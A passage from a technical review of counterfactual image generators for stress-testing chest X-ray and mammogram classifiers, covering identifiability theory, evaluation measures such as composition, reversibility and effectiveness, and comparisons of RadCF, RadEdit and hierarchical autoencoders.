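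| Method | What it can change | What it needs | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder (Stammel and colleagues; Roschewitz and colleagues) | Scanner, recorded sex | Many images with a record of each parent, including images from the target scanner or group | Anything unrecorded that goes along with the parent; traces of the old scanner in z |
| Adapted flow, RadCF (Xing and colleagues) | View, sex, age, effusion; presence of devices where recorded | A pretrained generator and a smaller set of images with records | Anything unrecorded that goes along with the parent; detail lost in compression |
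| Editing with masks, RadEdit (Pérez-García and colleagues) | Local findings, added or removed | A text-to-image model, a prompt and outlines for every image | The area outside both masks; correlated features that overlap the edit mask |
| Editing by prompt (Cooke and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues) | Findings and devices that the prompt can name | A text-to-image model and a prompt | Everything that tended to accompany the named finding in training |

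The causal route needs many training images but no expert time per image, because scanner and sex are usually already in the image file or the patient record. Roschewitz and colleagues trained on 64,989 chest X-rays from PadChest and 223,086 mammograms from EMBED. Even a large dataset can have few images from some scanners. More than 90% of EMBED comes from one scanner model, so the generator has to learn all the others from the remainder. RadEdit can edit images from datasets that were not used to train its diffusion model, but it needs masks, so someone has to outline the disease, and ideally also the drain, on each image.

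Masks also limit the method to changes that leave the existing outlines valid. Pérez-García and colleagues could not test how well a program that traces the lungs works on images with an enlarged heart, because enlarging the heart would move the border of the lung and make the outline wrong. The method also depends on the features to be separated being mostly in different places. Where a drain runs through the pneumothorax, the image-editing program has to restore the drain inside the area it is redrawing.

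These approaches are beginning to merge. Xing and colleagues replaced the text input of RadEdit's diffusion model with recorded values for view, sex, age and effusion, so their version needs neither prompts nor masks. For effusion, however, the original RadEdit with its masks preserved the rest of the image better. Masks are also hard to give up because, without one, a causal generator used to remove a pneumothorax can remove the chest drain too. This can happen if drains are not among the recorded parents, because the two appeared together in the training images, and prompted models make the same error for the same reason. Recording the presence of devices as a further parent, as Xing and colleagues did for a Brazilian collection called BRAX, lets the generator separate drains from pneumothorax if the collection also contains enough patients who have one without the other.

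## What theory says can be known from the data

A stress test with counterfactual images depends on a comparison that the training data never contain. PadChest, for example, never shows the same chest at the same moment on both a Philips and an Imaging Dynamics machine. De Brouwer (2022) points out in *Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables* that nobody can train a network to turn an image directly into its counterfactual without such pairs. A hospital could X-ray a few volunteers on both machines, but they would receive a second dose of radiation and would stand and breathe slightly differently the second time. If the attribute being changed is the patient's sex, no second image can exist.

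A generator learns from separate groups of patients, and assumptions link the groups. Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns how radiographs from Philips machines look. Intervention concerns how radiographs would look on average if a hospital sent every patient to a Philips machine. A counterfactual concerns how one patient's radiograph, already taken on another machine, would have looked on the Philips. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) starts from a theorem that information from a lower level does not in general determine the answers to questions at a higher one. A counterfactual is identifiable if every causal model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives the same answer.

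### Two models that fit the same data

In a simple example, one number x, such as average brightness, represents the whole image. The scanner s is 0 or 1, and u, which represents the patient, follows the standard normal distribution. Model A is x = s + u. Model B is x = s + (1 − 2s)u, which equals u on scanner 0 and 1 − u on scanner 1. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, both models produce the same distribution of images on each scanner, so no number of images could distinguish them.

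| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of x on scanner 0 | Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | Normal, mean 0, variance 1 |
| Distribution of x on scanner 1 | Normal, mean 1, variance 1 | Normal, mean 1, variance 1 |
| Scanner 1 counterfactual of an image with s = 0 and x = 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy of the rule "x above 1 is diseased" on scanner 1 counterfactuals, if disease means u above 0 | 100% | 0% |

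Abduction gives u = 0.8 in both models, but the prediction step then gives 1 + 0.8 in A and 1 − 0.8 in B. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, use a similar pair of models, with noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, to warn that a generator can fit its training data perfectly and still produce wrong counterfactuals. (SCM stands for structural causal model.)

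Errors in single images need not cancel out over a whole test set, as the last row of the table shows. The rule that a patient is diseased when x is above 1 is right for every patient on A's counterfactuals and wrong for every patient on B's. On the original scanner 0 images, it is right for 66% of patients, because it misses the diseased patients whose u lies between 0 and 1. The stress test would therefore report a gain of 34 percentage points with model A and a loss of 66 with model B. The images cannot show which model is correct, so a tester cannot tell from them whether the effect is a gain or a loss.

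Labelled images from scanner 1 would show which model is right, since the diseased patients have x above 1 in model A and below 1 in model B, but the tester doesn't have these images. Accuracy and AUC depend only on the joint distribution of images and labels on the new scanner, so a generator could swap the images of two patients with the same diagnosis without changing either score. Counting how many individual answers flip, however, requires the right image for each patient.

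The usual checks on a generator do not distinguish the two models either, because both models pass them. In each, a null intervention returns the original image, changing the scanner and then changing it back does too, and the altered images have exactly the same distribution as real images from the new scanner.

### What restores a single answer

Model B describes a scanner that makes the brightest patients the darkest, and most people would rule it out. To do so is to assume monotonicity, meaning that x rises with u on every scanner. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that this assumption is enough when the image is a single number, provided that its distribution and the mechanism are smooth. A monotone mechanism keeps patients in the same order, so a patient at a given percentile on one scanner stays at that percentile on the other:

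x′ = F<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>(F<sub>0</sub>(x)),

where F<sub>0</sub>(x) is the share of scanner 0 images with a value below x, and F<sub>1</sub> is the same for scanner 1. An x of 0.8 on scanner 0 is at the 79th percentile, which on scanner 1 corresponds to 1.8. The formula contains nothing that researchers cannot estimate from unpaired images.

With more than one dimension, patients no longer have a single order. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman construct a counterexample from any model whose noise u consists of several independent standard normal variables. They rotate u for some values of the parents and leave it unchanged for the others. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of this noise, so the rotated model fits the data just as well. But its counterfactuals differ whenever the parents change from a value where u is unrotated to one where it is rotated. The argument holds even with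 unlimited data, a known causal graph and no unobserved common causes, and it applies to both autoencoders and flows.

A two-number version of the scanner example shows what this can do to a test. On scanner 0, the image is (u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>). On scanner 1, it is

x<sub>1</sub> = 1 + u<sub>1</sub> cos θ − u<sub>2</sub> sin θ, x<sub>2</sub> = u<sub>1</sub> sin θ + u<sub>2</sub> cos θ.

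If a patient has the disease when u<sub>1</sub> is above 0 and the classifier flags an image when x<sub>1</sub> is above 1, the classifier's accuracy on the counterfactuals is 1 − θ/180°. It is 100% with no rotation, 90% at 18 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees. A rotation of 18 degrees mixes only a little of one patient feature into another, so it is not absurd in the way that model B is. If the true angle is zero, a generator that has learned 18 degrees will make the classifier look wrong on 10% of patients, even though it would be right on all of them on the real scanner.

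Chen and Du work out how closely two causal models have to match to give the same answer to every causal question. A sufficient condition, which they call exogenous isomorphism, is that a single relabelling of the noise turns one model into the other, whatever the values of the parents. Models A and B fail this condition because the relabelling would have to leave u unchanged on scanner 0 and reverse its sign on scanner 1. They then look for assumptions that guarantee the condition. One set applies to bijective models, in which each image corresponds to exactly one u once the parents are known, and must specify how each image changes when the parents change. Another set applies to triangular monotonic models, which compute variables in a fixed order, each increasing with its own noise. Any such order would be arbitrary for the pixels of a radiograph.

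De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, propose a condition that doesn't require the pixels to be ordered. Optimal transport moves one distribution onto another while keeping the average squared distance as small as possible. Yann Brenier proved that, under fairly general conditions, only one map does this, and that it is the gradient of a convex function. Such gradients are the many-dimensional counterpart of increasing functions. If, for every setting of the parents, the mechanism that produces the image is the optimal map from a known noise distribution, then only one such mechanism fits the data. In the two-number example, the optimal map is the one with θ = 0, because any rotation moves the points further than necessary.

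The theorem also requires that there be no unobserved common causes and that the images have a smooth, positive density over a convex region. It assumes uniform noise, although De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the true noise distribution is usually unknown and that the choice affects the counterfactuals. The largest assumption is that anatomy turns into pixels through the optimal map, the one with the smallest average squared distance. Nothing in the physics of an X-ray detector guarantees this. The assumption selects one of the many models that fit the data, and that model is the true one only if the real mechanism is the optimal map.

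De Brouwer shows that counterfactuals can be estimated approximately if the hidden variable is mainly a category, such as an unrecorded stage of disease, and patients in different categories respond visibly differently. As the data grow without limit, the average distance between the estimated and true counterfactual distributions is then at most δ, a bound on the spread of responses within a category. The result applies to images, and his image experiment rotated handwritten digits whose colour was the hidden category. It also requires the attribute being changed to vary continuously, so that each category can be followed from one value to the next. Exposure time might meet this condition, but manufacturer does not.

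### Which generators meet the conditions

None of the generators that testers have used on radiographs and mammograms fully meets these conditions. In their 2023 paper on the hierarchical autoencoder, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that an autoencoder whose prior ignores the parents is in general unidentifiable, because different values of the latent variables z can explain the images equally well. They also proposed a design whose prior depends on the parents, drawing on a proof that such a prior can narrow the possibilities for z. In 2025, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless counted the 2023 method among those that lack identification and therefore cannot support causal claims. The generators that Roschewitz and colleagues and Stammel and colleagues built on that method also have no guarantee of identification.

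Flow matching, and diffusion run backwards without added noise, link each image to exactly one noise value. This is not enough for identifiability in many dimensions, because rotating the noise is also a one-to-one mapping. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that RadCF, which works on compressed images, gives up identifiability in image space for higher resolution. RadEdit and the prompt-based editors do not specify a causal model of the image, so the theorems do not apply to them.

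The 2025 flow by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues comes closest. Training pairs the images in each batch with noise samples to minimize the total squared distance between them. All images in a batch must share the same parent values, since otherwise the pairing would link the noise to the parents and spoil abduction. The pairings approach the true optimal map only as the batches grow, and high-dimensional data such as images need very large batches. On chest radiographs of 192 by 192 pixels, the flow did better than a plain flow at changing the recorded race but worse at changing the disease. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this may be due to a poor approximation of the optimal map or a violation of the assumption about common causes.

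They also tested the theory on a problem with a known solution. The program is given one point on an ellipse and its angle, and must draw the rest of the ellipse. An earlier flow, from other researchers, had an average error of 607%. With 50 computing steps, the new flow had an error of 0.76% with optimal transport and 2.3% without it. With two steps, the errors were 1.06% and 33.6%. The theorem does not cover the flow without optimal transport, yet that flow came close to the correct answer with 50 steps, so a missing guarantee does not prove that the counterfactuals are wrong. The same accuracy may not hold for X-ray images, which have tens of thousands of pixels, whereas an ellipse has two noise variables.

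For generators without a guarantee, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest measuring how wrong the counterfactuals could be. They train a second generator to fit the data as well as the first while disagreeing with its counterfactuals as much as possible. In an example that meets the one-dimensional condition, the second generator's fit worsened as soon as it began to disagree. In a two-dimensional example without identification, the fit stayed good until the mean squared disagreement was about 1. The intervention itself changed the output by about 1 on the same measure, so the possible error was about as large as the effect.

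Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's method works with any measure of disagreement, so a tester could use it to estimate how much a stress-test score can differ between two generators that fit the images equally well. That would be more relevant to a hospital's decision than a difference between pixels. However, the tester would have to train a second image generator with an objective that they found unstable in its simplest form. A small disagreement would be only moderately reassuring, because the search may have missed a generator that fits equally well but disagrees more.

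### What the causal model takes for granted

Even a generator that met every mathematical condition would depend on its causal graph, the diagram of which variables affect which. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues stress that any conclusion from their method strictly depends on the assumed model being correct. In the graph that Xing and colleagues tried, a pleural effusion influences the view, so adding an effusion can also change the view unless the tester holds it fixed. In the cases where the graph called for a change of view, a classifier trained on real images detected the effusion at the same rate, 0.827, whether the edit changed the view or held it fixed. Checking that the requested disease is present therefore doesn't help in choosing the graph.

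The assumption that there are no unobserved common causes is harder to defend. Suppose switching from scanner 0 to scanner 1 really raises x by 0.5, but the hospital also sends sicker patients to scanner 1, which raises the average there by another 0.5. The images from the two scanners then differ by 1.0 on average, and model A fits them perfectly. Its counterfactuals add 1.0 to every patient's image, so half of the supposed scanner effect is due to illness. Monotonicity doesn't rule out this error, because x rises with u on both scanners. Checking whether the inferred u is unrelated to the scanner doesn't reveal it either, because the model's scanner effect already includes the difference in illness.

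More records can sometimes solve the problem. If the hospital recorded which department ordered each X-ray, and the department explains why sicker patients go to scanner 1, the generator can take the department into account. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues show that a one-to-one mechanism is then enough, without optimal transport, if the department also affects the noise strongly enough. They extend this result to instrumental variables, which influence the choice of scanner and affect the image only through that choice. A scanner being out of service for a day might be one example. Xing and colleagues concede that real data probably violate the assumption of no unobserved causes, and that nobody can test the assumption directly from such data. They argue that the images may still be useful in practice, and support this with experiments on classifiers that had learned a shortcut.

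The training images from the target scanner also have to include the relevant kinds of patient. If a hospital uses a mobile machine only for bedridden patients, no training image shows what a standing outpatient would look like on it. The generator will still produce such an image by combining what it has learned about the machine with what it has learned about outpatients. The identification theorems do not justify this, because they take as given the distribution of images for each combination of parents, and this combination has no images. The same applies to a disease that no patient on the target scanner had.

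### Changing a patient's recorded sex or race

A hospital could image a patient on a different scanner, but it could not change the patient's sex or race. Xing and colleagues describe a change of age or sex as a "counterfactual appearance query", a question about how the radiograph would look if the patient were older or of a different sex, and they acknowledge that such edits have ethical limitations.

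The difficulty is greater for race. The chest X-ray models of 2023 and 2025 both treat recorded race as a direct cause of the image, alongside sex, age and disease. In the 2025 experiments, a classifier predicted recorded race from real radiographs with an AUC of 0.95. This shows that the images contain information about race, but not where it comes from. Possible sources include body size and tissue, patient positioning, the machines at the hospitals that different groups attend, and how ill patients are at referral. Unless these are recorded as separate parents, a generator trained to change race will change them too, to the extent that they differ between groups in its training images.

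Referral can distort a test of how a patient's sex affects the classifier in a similar way. Suppose the women in a collection had their X-rays at a later stage of pneumonia than the men. Changing a man's radiograph into a woman's would then also make his pneumonia more visible, and the classifier would appear to work better on women than it does on women at the same stage of disease as the men. The test result would reflect the women in that collection and how doctors referred them, rather than the effect of sex on a radiograph.

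The usual reply is that the edit is still a practical test. A developer who finds that a pneumonia classifier changes its answers when the recorded sex changes has learned something useful, even without knowing whether breast tissue or positioning is responsible. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues took this view in 2023 and judged their images by measurable properties instead of waiting for a proof of identifiability. By 2025, however, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warned that good scores on such properties are not evidence of causal validity.

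The pragmatic reply supports the claim that a classifier is sensitive to features that differ between the recorded groups, but not the claim that a particular man would have received a different diagnosis had he been a woman. It also doesn't show the developer what to fix. If the classifier is responding to positioning, the staff who take the X-rays may need to change how they do it, whereas a response to breast tissue calls for different training data.

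### When the finding disappears

A stress test also assumes that a change of scanner or sex leaves the disease visible. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and the generator accidentally erases the finding from 10% of the diseased images. The classifier treats these images as healthy and flags only 10% of them, while their label remains "diseased". Measured sensitivity becomes

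0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.73.

The test shows a loss of 0.07 even though the scanner has no effect. The loss equals λ(Se − FPR), where λ is the share of findings that are erased, Se the sensitivity and FPR the false positive rate. The AUC also falls. If λ is 0.1 and the images with erased findings receive scores like those of healthy patients, an AUC of 0.90 drops to 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86.

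The loss can also change the ranking of classifiers. If a second classifier had a sensitivity of 0.79 and a false positive rate of 0.30, its measured sensitivity would fall only to about 0.74, overtaking the first classifier's. It would appear more robust because its false alarms include more of the images from which disease was erased. The opposite fault, adding disease to healthy images, raises the measured false positive rate. If 5% of healthy images gained a convincing sign of disease, the first classifier's measured rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.135.

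Running the generator without changing any attribute may not reveal the fault. In Roschewitz and colleagues' generator, a null intervention returns the original image by construction, so the finding can disappear only when the scanner or sex changes, and the tester has to check for it in the changed images. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, a classifier trained on real images gave the same effusion status before and after the edit in 73% of cases when RadCF changed the view and in 81% when it changed the sex. For a hierarchical autoencoder, the figures were 71% and 67%. The disagreements include the classifier's own mistakes, and effusions that appeared as well as ones that vanished, so they do not give λ directly, but they do show that an assumed loss of 10% is not unreasonably high.

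If λ were known, the tester could undo the calculation: (0.73 − 0.10 × 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.80. However, a real scanner with poorer contrast can also hide a faint pneumonia. The patient is still ill, and the resulting fall in sensitivity is what the test is meant to measure. A radiologist who looks only at the altered image and sees no pneumonia cannot tell whether the generator erased it or the real scanner would have hidden it too.

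## What automatic measurements of the images show

No true counterfactual image exists to compare with a generated radiograph, so researchers measure properties that every correct counterfactual should have. In 2023, Monteiro and colleagues derived three such measurements (composition, reversibility and effectiveness) from the axioms of Pearl's theory of causality. Other researchers have added measures of realism and of unnecessary change. A computer can calculate all of them for thousands of images, but images can score well on any one of them and still make a stress test misleading.

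### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

Composition tests the null intervention, in which an image passes through the generator with every parent left as it was. A correct generator returns the same image. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, write the error as

composition<sub>m</sub>(x) = d(x, f<sub>∅</sub><sup>m</sup>(x)),

where f<sub>∅</sub> is one pass through the generator without any change, m is the number of passes, and d is a distance between images. They report the error after one pass and after ten, since small errors accumulate.

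To test reversibility, the tester changes an attribute of an image, changes it back and measures how far the result is from the original. Melistas and colleagues left this measurement out because not every intervention can be undone. For example, simulating a scanner with poor contrast removes detail that a second edit might not restore.

The result depends on the choice of distance. The simplest is the absolute difference between pixels. Most researchers prefer LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which feeds both images to a network trained on photographs and compares the network's internal responses. The two distances ranked generators in opposite orders when Melistas and colleagues tested them on photographs of faces. After a null intervention, the hierarchical autoencoder had a larger pixel difference than a generative adversarial network, or GAN (129.4 against 115.3),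 but a much smaller LPIPS (0.063 against 0.290). Melistas and colleagues found that LPIPS agreed better with what they saw in the pictures.

However, LPIPS combines differences across the whole image, so a small pneumothorax could vanish with little effect on the score. Xing and colleagues report the median LPIPS over the test set, which can also hide damage to a minority of images. For RadCF, their generator, the median composition error was 0.017 and the standard deviation 0.029, which suggests that it reproduced some images much less faithfully than the typical one.

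Effectiveness measures whether the requested attribute appears in the edited image. No radiologist looks at the images, so testers check them with a pseudo-oracle, which is a classifier trained on real images. For a category such as view, the score is the share of edited images that the pseudo-oracle classifies as having the requested value. For age, it is the average difference between the requested age and the predicted age. Testers also run pseudo-oracles for the attributes that should have stayed the same.

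In Roschewitz and colleagues' tests of effectiveness, a scanner classifier identified the requested scanner in 94% of the edited PadChest radiographs and 77% of the edited EMBED mammograms. For changes of recorded sex in PadChest, the figure was also 77%. If the other 23% of the mammograms still looked like images from the original scanner, a stress test would underestimate the scanner's effect, and a true accuracy loss of 0.10 would be measured as about 0.077. The 94% for PadChest may overstate how well the edits worked, because the classifier could respond to the text imprinted on some Imaging Dynamics radiographs even if the generator had changed little else.

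A program that returns every image unchanged scores perfectly on composition and reversibility, so only effectiveness reveals the problem. A generator that ignores the requested parents behaves almost the same way. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, consider hierarchical autoencoders especially prone to this because their latent variables contain many more numbers than the image itself. A generator rewarded only for matching the look of the target group can fail in the opposite way, losing the patient's individual features and drawing a typical member of that group. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues encode each counterfactual again during training and penalise the generator if the latent variables no longer match those of the original.

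Two results from Xing and colleagues show that a good reversibility score doesn't mean a generator made the requested change. When they requested a different age from a hierarchical autoencoder, its median reversibility error was 0.000, the best possible. But the age pseudo-oracle's estimates for the edited images differed from the requested age by 22.5 years on average, so the autoencoder had probably changed very little. In a separate experiment, they adapted RadCF to different amounts of the NIH data. With 2% of the data, effusion changed as requested in 65.7% of cases, and the reversibility error was 0.047. With 25%, the error fell to 0.024, but the success rate fell to 40.5%. A tester who looked only at reversibility would therefore choose the version that made fewer of the requested changes.

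### Realism and minimality

Measures of realism compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. The most common is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A network called Inception v3, trained on photographs, turns every image into a list of features. With m and C for the mean and covariance of the features, p for the real images and q for the generated ones,

FID = ‖m<sub>q</sub> − m<sub>p</sub>‖² + Tr(C<sub>q</sub> + C<sub>p</sub> − 2(C<sub>q</sub>C<sub>p</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>),

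where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula treats both sets of features as normal distributions. The kernel inception distance, KID, drops this assumption and compares the features pair by pair:

KID = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(r, g)].

Here r and r′ are the features of two real images, g and g′ are those of two generated ones, and k is a degree-three polynomial that measures similarity. The result is zero if real images resemble generated ones as much as images within each group resemble one another. The Fréchet radiomic distance applies the FID formula to radiomic features, so it doesn't rely on a network trained on photographs. Radiomic features are standard measurements of brightness, shape and texture in medical images.

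None of these distances measures whether an edited image still shows the same patient. A generator could replace each patient with a different, equally realistic one and still get a perfect score. Unedited images would also score very well, because they are real. To check mammograms edited to look like those from a Senograph 2000D, a tester should compare them with real 2000D images. A reference set that mixes images from all scanners would give a good score to a generator that left the images unchanged.

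The same problem arises when the edit changes a disease. Xing and colleagues compare edited images with the whole training set, and only 11.9% of NIH radiographs show an effusion. If a generator perfectly reversed the effusion status of every test image, most of the edited images would show an effusion. The edited set would then differ from the training set even though the edits were correct, and a generator that failed to add effusions could score better.

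Minimality means that an edit changes no more than it has to. Melistas and colleagues measure it with the counterfactual latent divergence, or CLD. Let D be the distance from the original to its counterfactual. S<sub>old</sub> is the set of distances from the original to real images with the original attribute value, and S<sub>new</sub> is the set of distances to real images with the new value. Then

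CLD = log(w<sub>1</sub> · exp P(S<sub>new</sub> ≤ D) + w<sub>2</sub> · exp P(S<sub>old</sub> ≥ D)).

The weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> depend on how much the attribute affects the image, and the distances come from a separately trained autoencoder. To get a low score, the counterfactual must be further from the original than most images with the attribute's old value, but closer than most images with the new one. An unchanged copy of the original does badly because no image with the old value is closer to the original.

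This definition works poorly for scanner changes. If patients differ more than scanners do, a correct edit of one patient's mammogram should stay closer to the original than any other patient's mammogram from the same machine. CLD would then penalise the edit almost as heavily as it would an untouched copy. Testers learn more about these changes by checking each attribute that should have stayed the same.

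### Four generators on the same chest X-rays

Xing and colleagues compared RadCF with three other generators on NIH chest X-rays of 256 by 256 pixels: a hierarchical autoencoder, a diffusion model that works on compressed images, and the 2025 flow model by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, which works directly on pixels. All the percentages below come from pseudo-oracles.

| Measurement | Hierarchical autoencoder | Diffusion | Flow on pixels | RadCF |
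|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested view appears | 97.6% | 95.7% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Sex preserved when the view changes | 73.4% | 95.3% | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| Requested effusion status appears | 99.1% | 33.8% | 49.7% | 65.9% |
| Sex preserved when effusion changes | 77.1% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Requested sex appears | 98.1% | 74.3% | 81.8% | 96.4% |
| Average error after a change of age | 22.5 years | 15.5 years | 15.2 years | 9.4 years |
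| Composition error (LPIPS) | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Reversibility error after a change of view | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.116 |
| KID × 100 after a change of view | 7.01 | 3.02 | 1.98 | 0.53 |

The autoencoder's results on sex are the most worrying for stress testing. When the tester requested only a change of view, the sex pseudo-oracle classified more than a quarter of the autoencoder's images as a different sex. If a diagnostic classifier did worse on these images, the cause could be the view, the altered sex or both. The pseudo-oracle had an AUC of 0.995 on real NIH images, so it rarely makes mistakes on ordinary radiographs. It may be less reliable on the autoencoder's images, which had by far the worst KID, and some of the apparent changes of sex could be classification errors. Even then, images that a good sex classifier gets wrong would be poor test data for a pneumonia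 classifier.

Xing and colleagues reasonably judge RadCF to have the best overall balance, although it was not best on every measurement. The flow on pixels returned images more faithfully, and RadCF had the largest reversibility error of the four after a change of view. Changing several parents at once made RadCF's results only slightly worse. With two, three or four random changes per image, the requested view still appeared in over 99% of cases, and the average reversibility error rose from 0.055 to 0.069. This is relevant to tests that change scanner and sex together, although scanner was not among the parents here.

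The autoencoder's 99.1% for effusion can't be compared directly with the other models' scores, because Xing and colleagues had given it the extra round of training with classifiers. They used five classifiers in that training and a different network to score effusion, but both the training and the score depended on whether a classifier recognised an effusion. The autoencoder's high effusion score also came with larger errors on other measures. After a change of effusion, its reversibility error was 0.246, compared with 0.034 to 0.058 for the others, and apparent age was off by 14.7 years, compared with less than six.

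SDXL, a general-purpose text-to-image program that Xing and colleagues prompted to change effusion, showed a similar pattern. In a comparison with three versions of RadEdit, it had the lowest composition error (0.015) and the highest success rate for effusion (77.6%). Yet the pseudo-oracles detected the original view in only 75% of its images and the original sex in 68%. Composition error did not capture these unwanted changes because they occurred only when the prompt requested something new.

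Xing and colleagues also checked u, the noise that abduction infers from the image, for traces of the original attributes by training a linear classifier to predict each attribute from it. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than chance. For a version of RadCF in which only the flow had been adapted, the AUC was 0.967 for view, 0.761 for sex and 0.571 for effusion. For the flow on pixels, it was 0.972, 0.832 and 0.833. In both cases, u therefore still contained almost all the information about the original view, even though edits of the view nearly always succeeded. The comparison does not include a diffusion model, so it does not test Xing and colleagues' claim that flows leave fewer traces than diffusion.

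### Why an earlier benchmark favoured the autoencoder

Two years earlier, Melistas and colleagues had found the hierarchical autoencoder best on most datasets and measurements. On brain scans, its composition error was 0.101, compared with 0.306 for a plain autoencoder and 0.268 for a GAN. When the models were used to change the volume of the brain's ventricles, its error in that volume was 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the plain autoencoder and 0.22 for the GAN. Its FID on these scans was also the best, at 75 compared with 278 and 114.

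The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they measured the autoencoder against different models. Melistas and colleagues compared it only with the plain autoencoder and the GAN, and left diffusion models for future work. The autoencoder could easily beat those two and still lose to later diffusion and flow models, because the plain autoencoder produced blurred images and the GAN distorted the brain's grey and white matter.

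Resolution probably matters as well. The images in the 2024 benchmark were handwritten digits of 32 by 32 pixels, faces of 64 by 64 and brain slices of 192 by 192. When Melistas and colleagues tried the autoencoder on faces of 256 by 256 pixels, it failed. They suggest that the classifiers in the extra training round lose their influence over individual pixels as images grow. Xing and colleagues also used an autoencoder with the extra training at 256 by 256 pixels. Theirs was small, with 8.1 million trainable parameters, about 1% as many as RadCF's flow trained from scratch, so a larger autoencoder might have done better.

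In the benchmark, the extra training improved the autoencoder's results on faces, where the images otherwise didn't show the requested attributes. It made the results worse on brain scans, which showed the requested changes even without the extra training. The brain data were unusually uniform, since all the scans came from machines with the same field strength, and the 10,780 training slices came from only 180 people.

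The scores cannot be combined, because Melistas and colleagues calculated LPIPS with a different network than Xing and colleagues did, and FID and KID have different scales. Neither comparison includes a generator like that of Roschewitz and colleagues, an autoencoder without extra training that changes which scanner an image of about 224 by 224 pixels appears to come from. The poor results in the NIH comparison are a reason to check such a generator for unwanted changes of sex or disease, but they do not show that it makes them.

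### How much depends on the pseudo-oracle

Pseudo-oracles are imperfect classifiers, and they recognise some attributes much less accurately than others. On real NIH images, the pseudo-oracles used by Xing and colleagues had an AUC of 1.000 for view, but 0.863 for effusion in posteroanterior images and 0.812 in anteroposterior ones. On anteroposterior images from BRAX, the Brazilian collection, the AUC for effusion was 0.663, so success rates for effusion from that pseudo-oracle are unreliable.

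A pseudo-oracle can also learn a shortcut. The view and the presence of effusion are correlated in hospital data, so a single effusion classifier could partly be detecting the view. Xing and colleagues therefore trained a separate effusion classifier for each view. For most edits, they used the classifier for the view that the edited image appeared to show, in case the generator had accidentally changed the view.

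Six publicly available classifiers, with AUCs between 0.756 and 0.864 for effusion, scored the same edited images to test how much the results depended on the pseudo-oracle. RadCF changed effusion in 32.0% of cases when measured with one of these classifiers and 47.2% with two others, compared with 65.9% with the study's own pseudo-oracle.

Part of this spread comes from the classifiers' own mistakes. If an edit removes an effusion perfectly, a classifier's output changes from yes to no only if it classifies both images correctly. If its errors on the two images are independent, the probability of this is its sensitivity times its specificity, which ranges from 0.48 to 0.62 across the six classifiers. Dividing RadCF's rates by these values gives a success rate of 74% to 77% for five of the classifiers and 67% for the weakest. The independence assumption is crude, but the calculation suggests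 that the six classifiers disagree less about the images than their raw rates imply.

The ranking of generators was much more stable. The six classifiers ranked seven versions of the generators almost identically, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.949, and disagreed only on the order of two middle versions with close rates. The autoencoder with extra training came first under every classifier, with rates from 62.7% to 76.6%. Xing and colleagues write that RadCF stayed at the top throughout, but this is true only if that autoencoder is left out. Without the extra training, the autoencoder reached 26.1% to 43.8% and ranked below RadCF every time.

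The advantage from extra training was therefore not specific to one pseudo-oracle. But when the autoencoder's rates are divided in the same way as RadCF's, the result exceeds 100% for all six classifiers, which is impossible for a true success rate. Either the classifiers' errors on the two images are not independent, or the autoencoder's changes are easier for a classifier to recognise than real differences between patients.

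These checks support using effectiveness to compare generators, at least for effusion, but they don't support reading any single rate as the share of edits that worked. For view, sex and age, Xing and colleagues repeated the scoring with only one other classifier, so they did not establish that those rankings are as stable as the ones for effusion. Scanner classifiers need the same checks before anyone relies on the 94% and 77% reported by Roschewitz and colleagues.

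### Exaggerated attributes

The training objective can lead the generator to exaggerate a disease it is supposed to preserve. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.7 to a patient's faint effusion, and the generator has to change only the patient's recorded sex. The objective also includes effusion, so that the generator preserves it. With a hard label of "yes" for effusion, the penalty is −log q, where q is the classifier's probability of effusion for the edited image. The penalty is 0.36 if the effusion stays as it was, but only 0.01 if the generator makes it obvious enough to raise q to 0.99.

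With a soft label, the target is the original probability, 0.7. The penalty becomes

−0.7 · log q − 0.3 · log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.7. Exaggeration now raises the penalty, from 0.61 at q = 0.7 to 1.39 at q = 0.99. Xia and colleagues found that soft labels reduce the problem.

The usual effectiveness score misses amplification because it only measures whether the pseudo-oracle still detects an effusion. A faint effusion that has become a large one counts as preserved, and exaggeration can raise the score by pushing borderline cases over the threshold. Testers can check for amplification by comparing the pseudo-oracle's probabilities before and after the edit. If only the scanner or sex was changed but the average probability of effusion rises among patients who have one, the edited images are probably easier to diagnose than the originals.

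Roschewitz and colleagues left out the extra training and accepted a generator that follows some requests less reliably, as the 77% for mammograms shows. This may be the better compromise for a stress test. A missed scanner change tends to weaken the measured effect, whereas exaggerated disease can make a classifier look robust when it is not.

### The null intervention as a control

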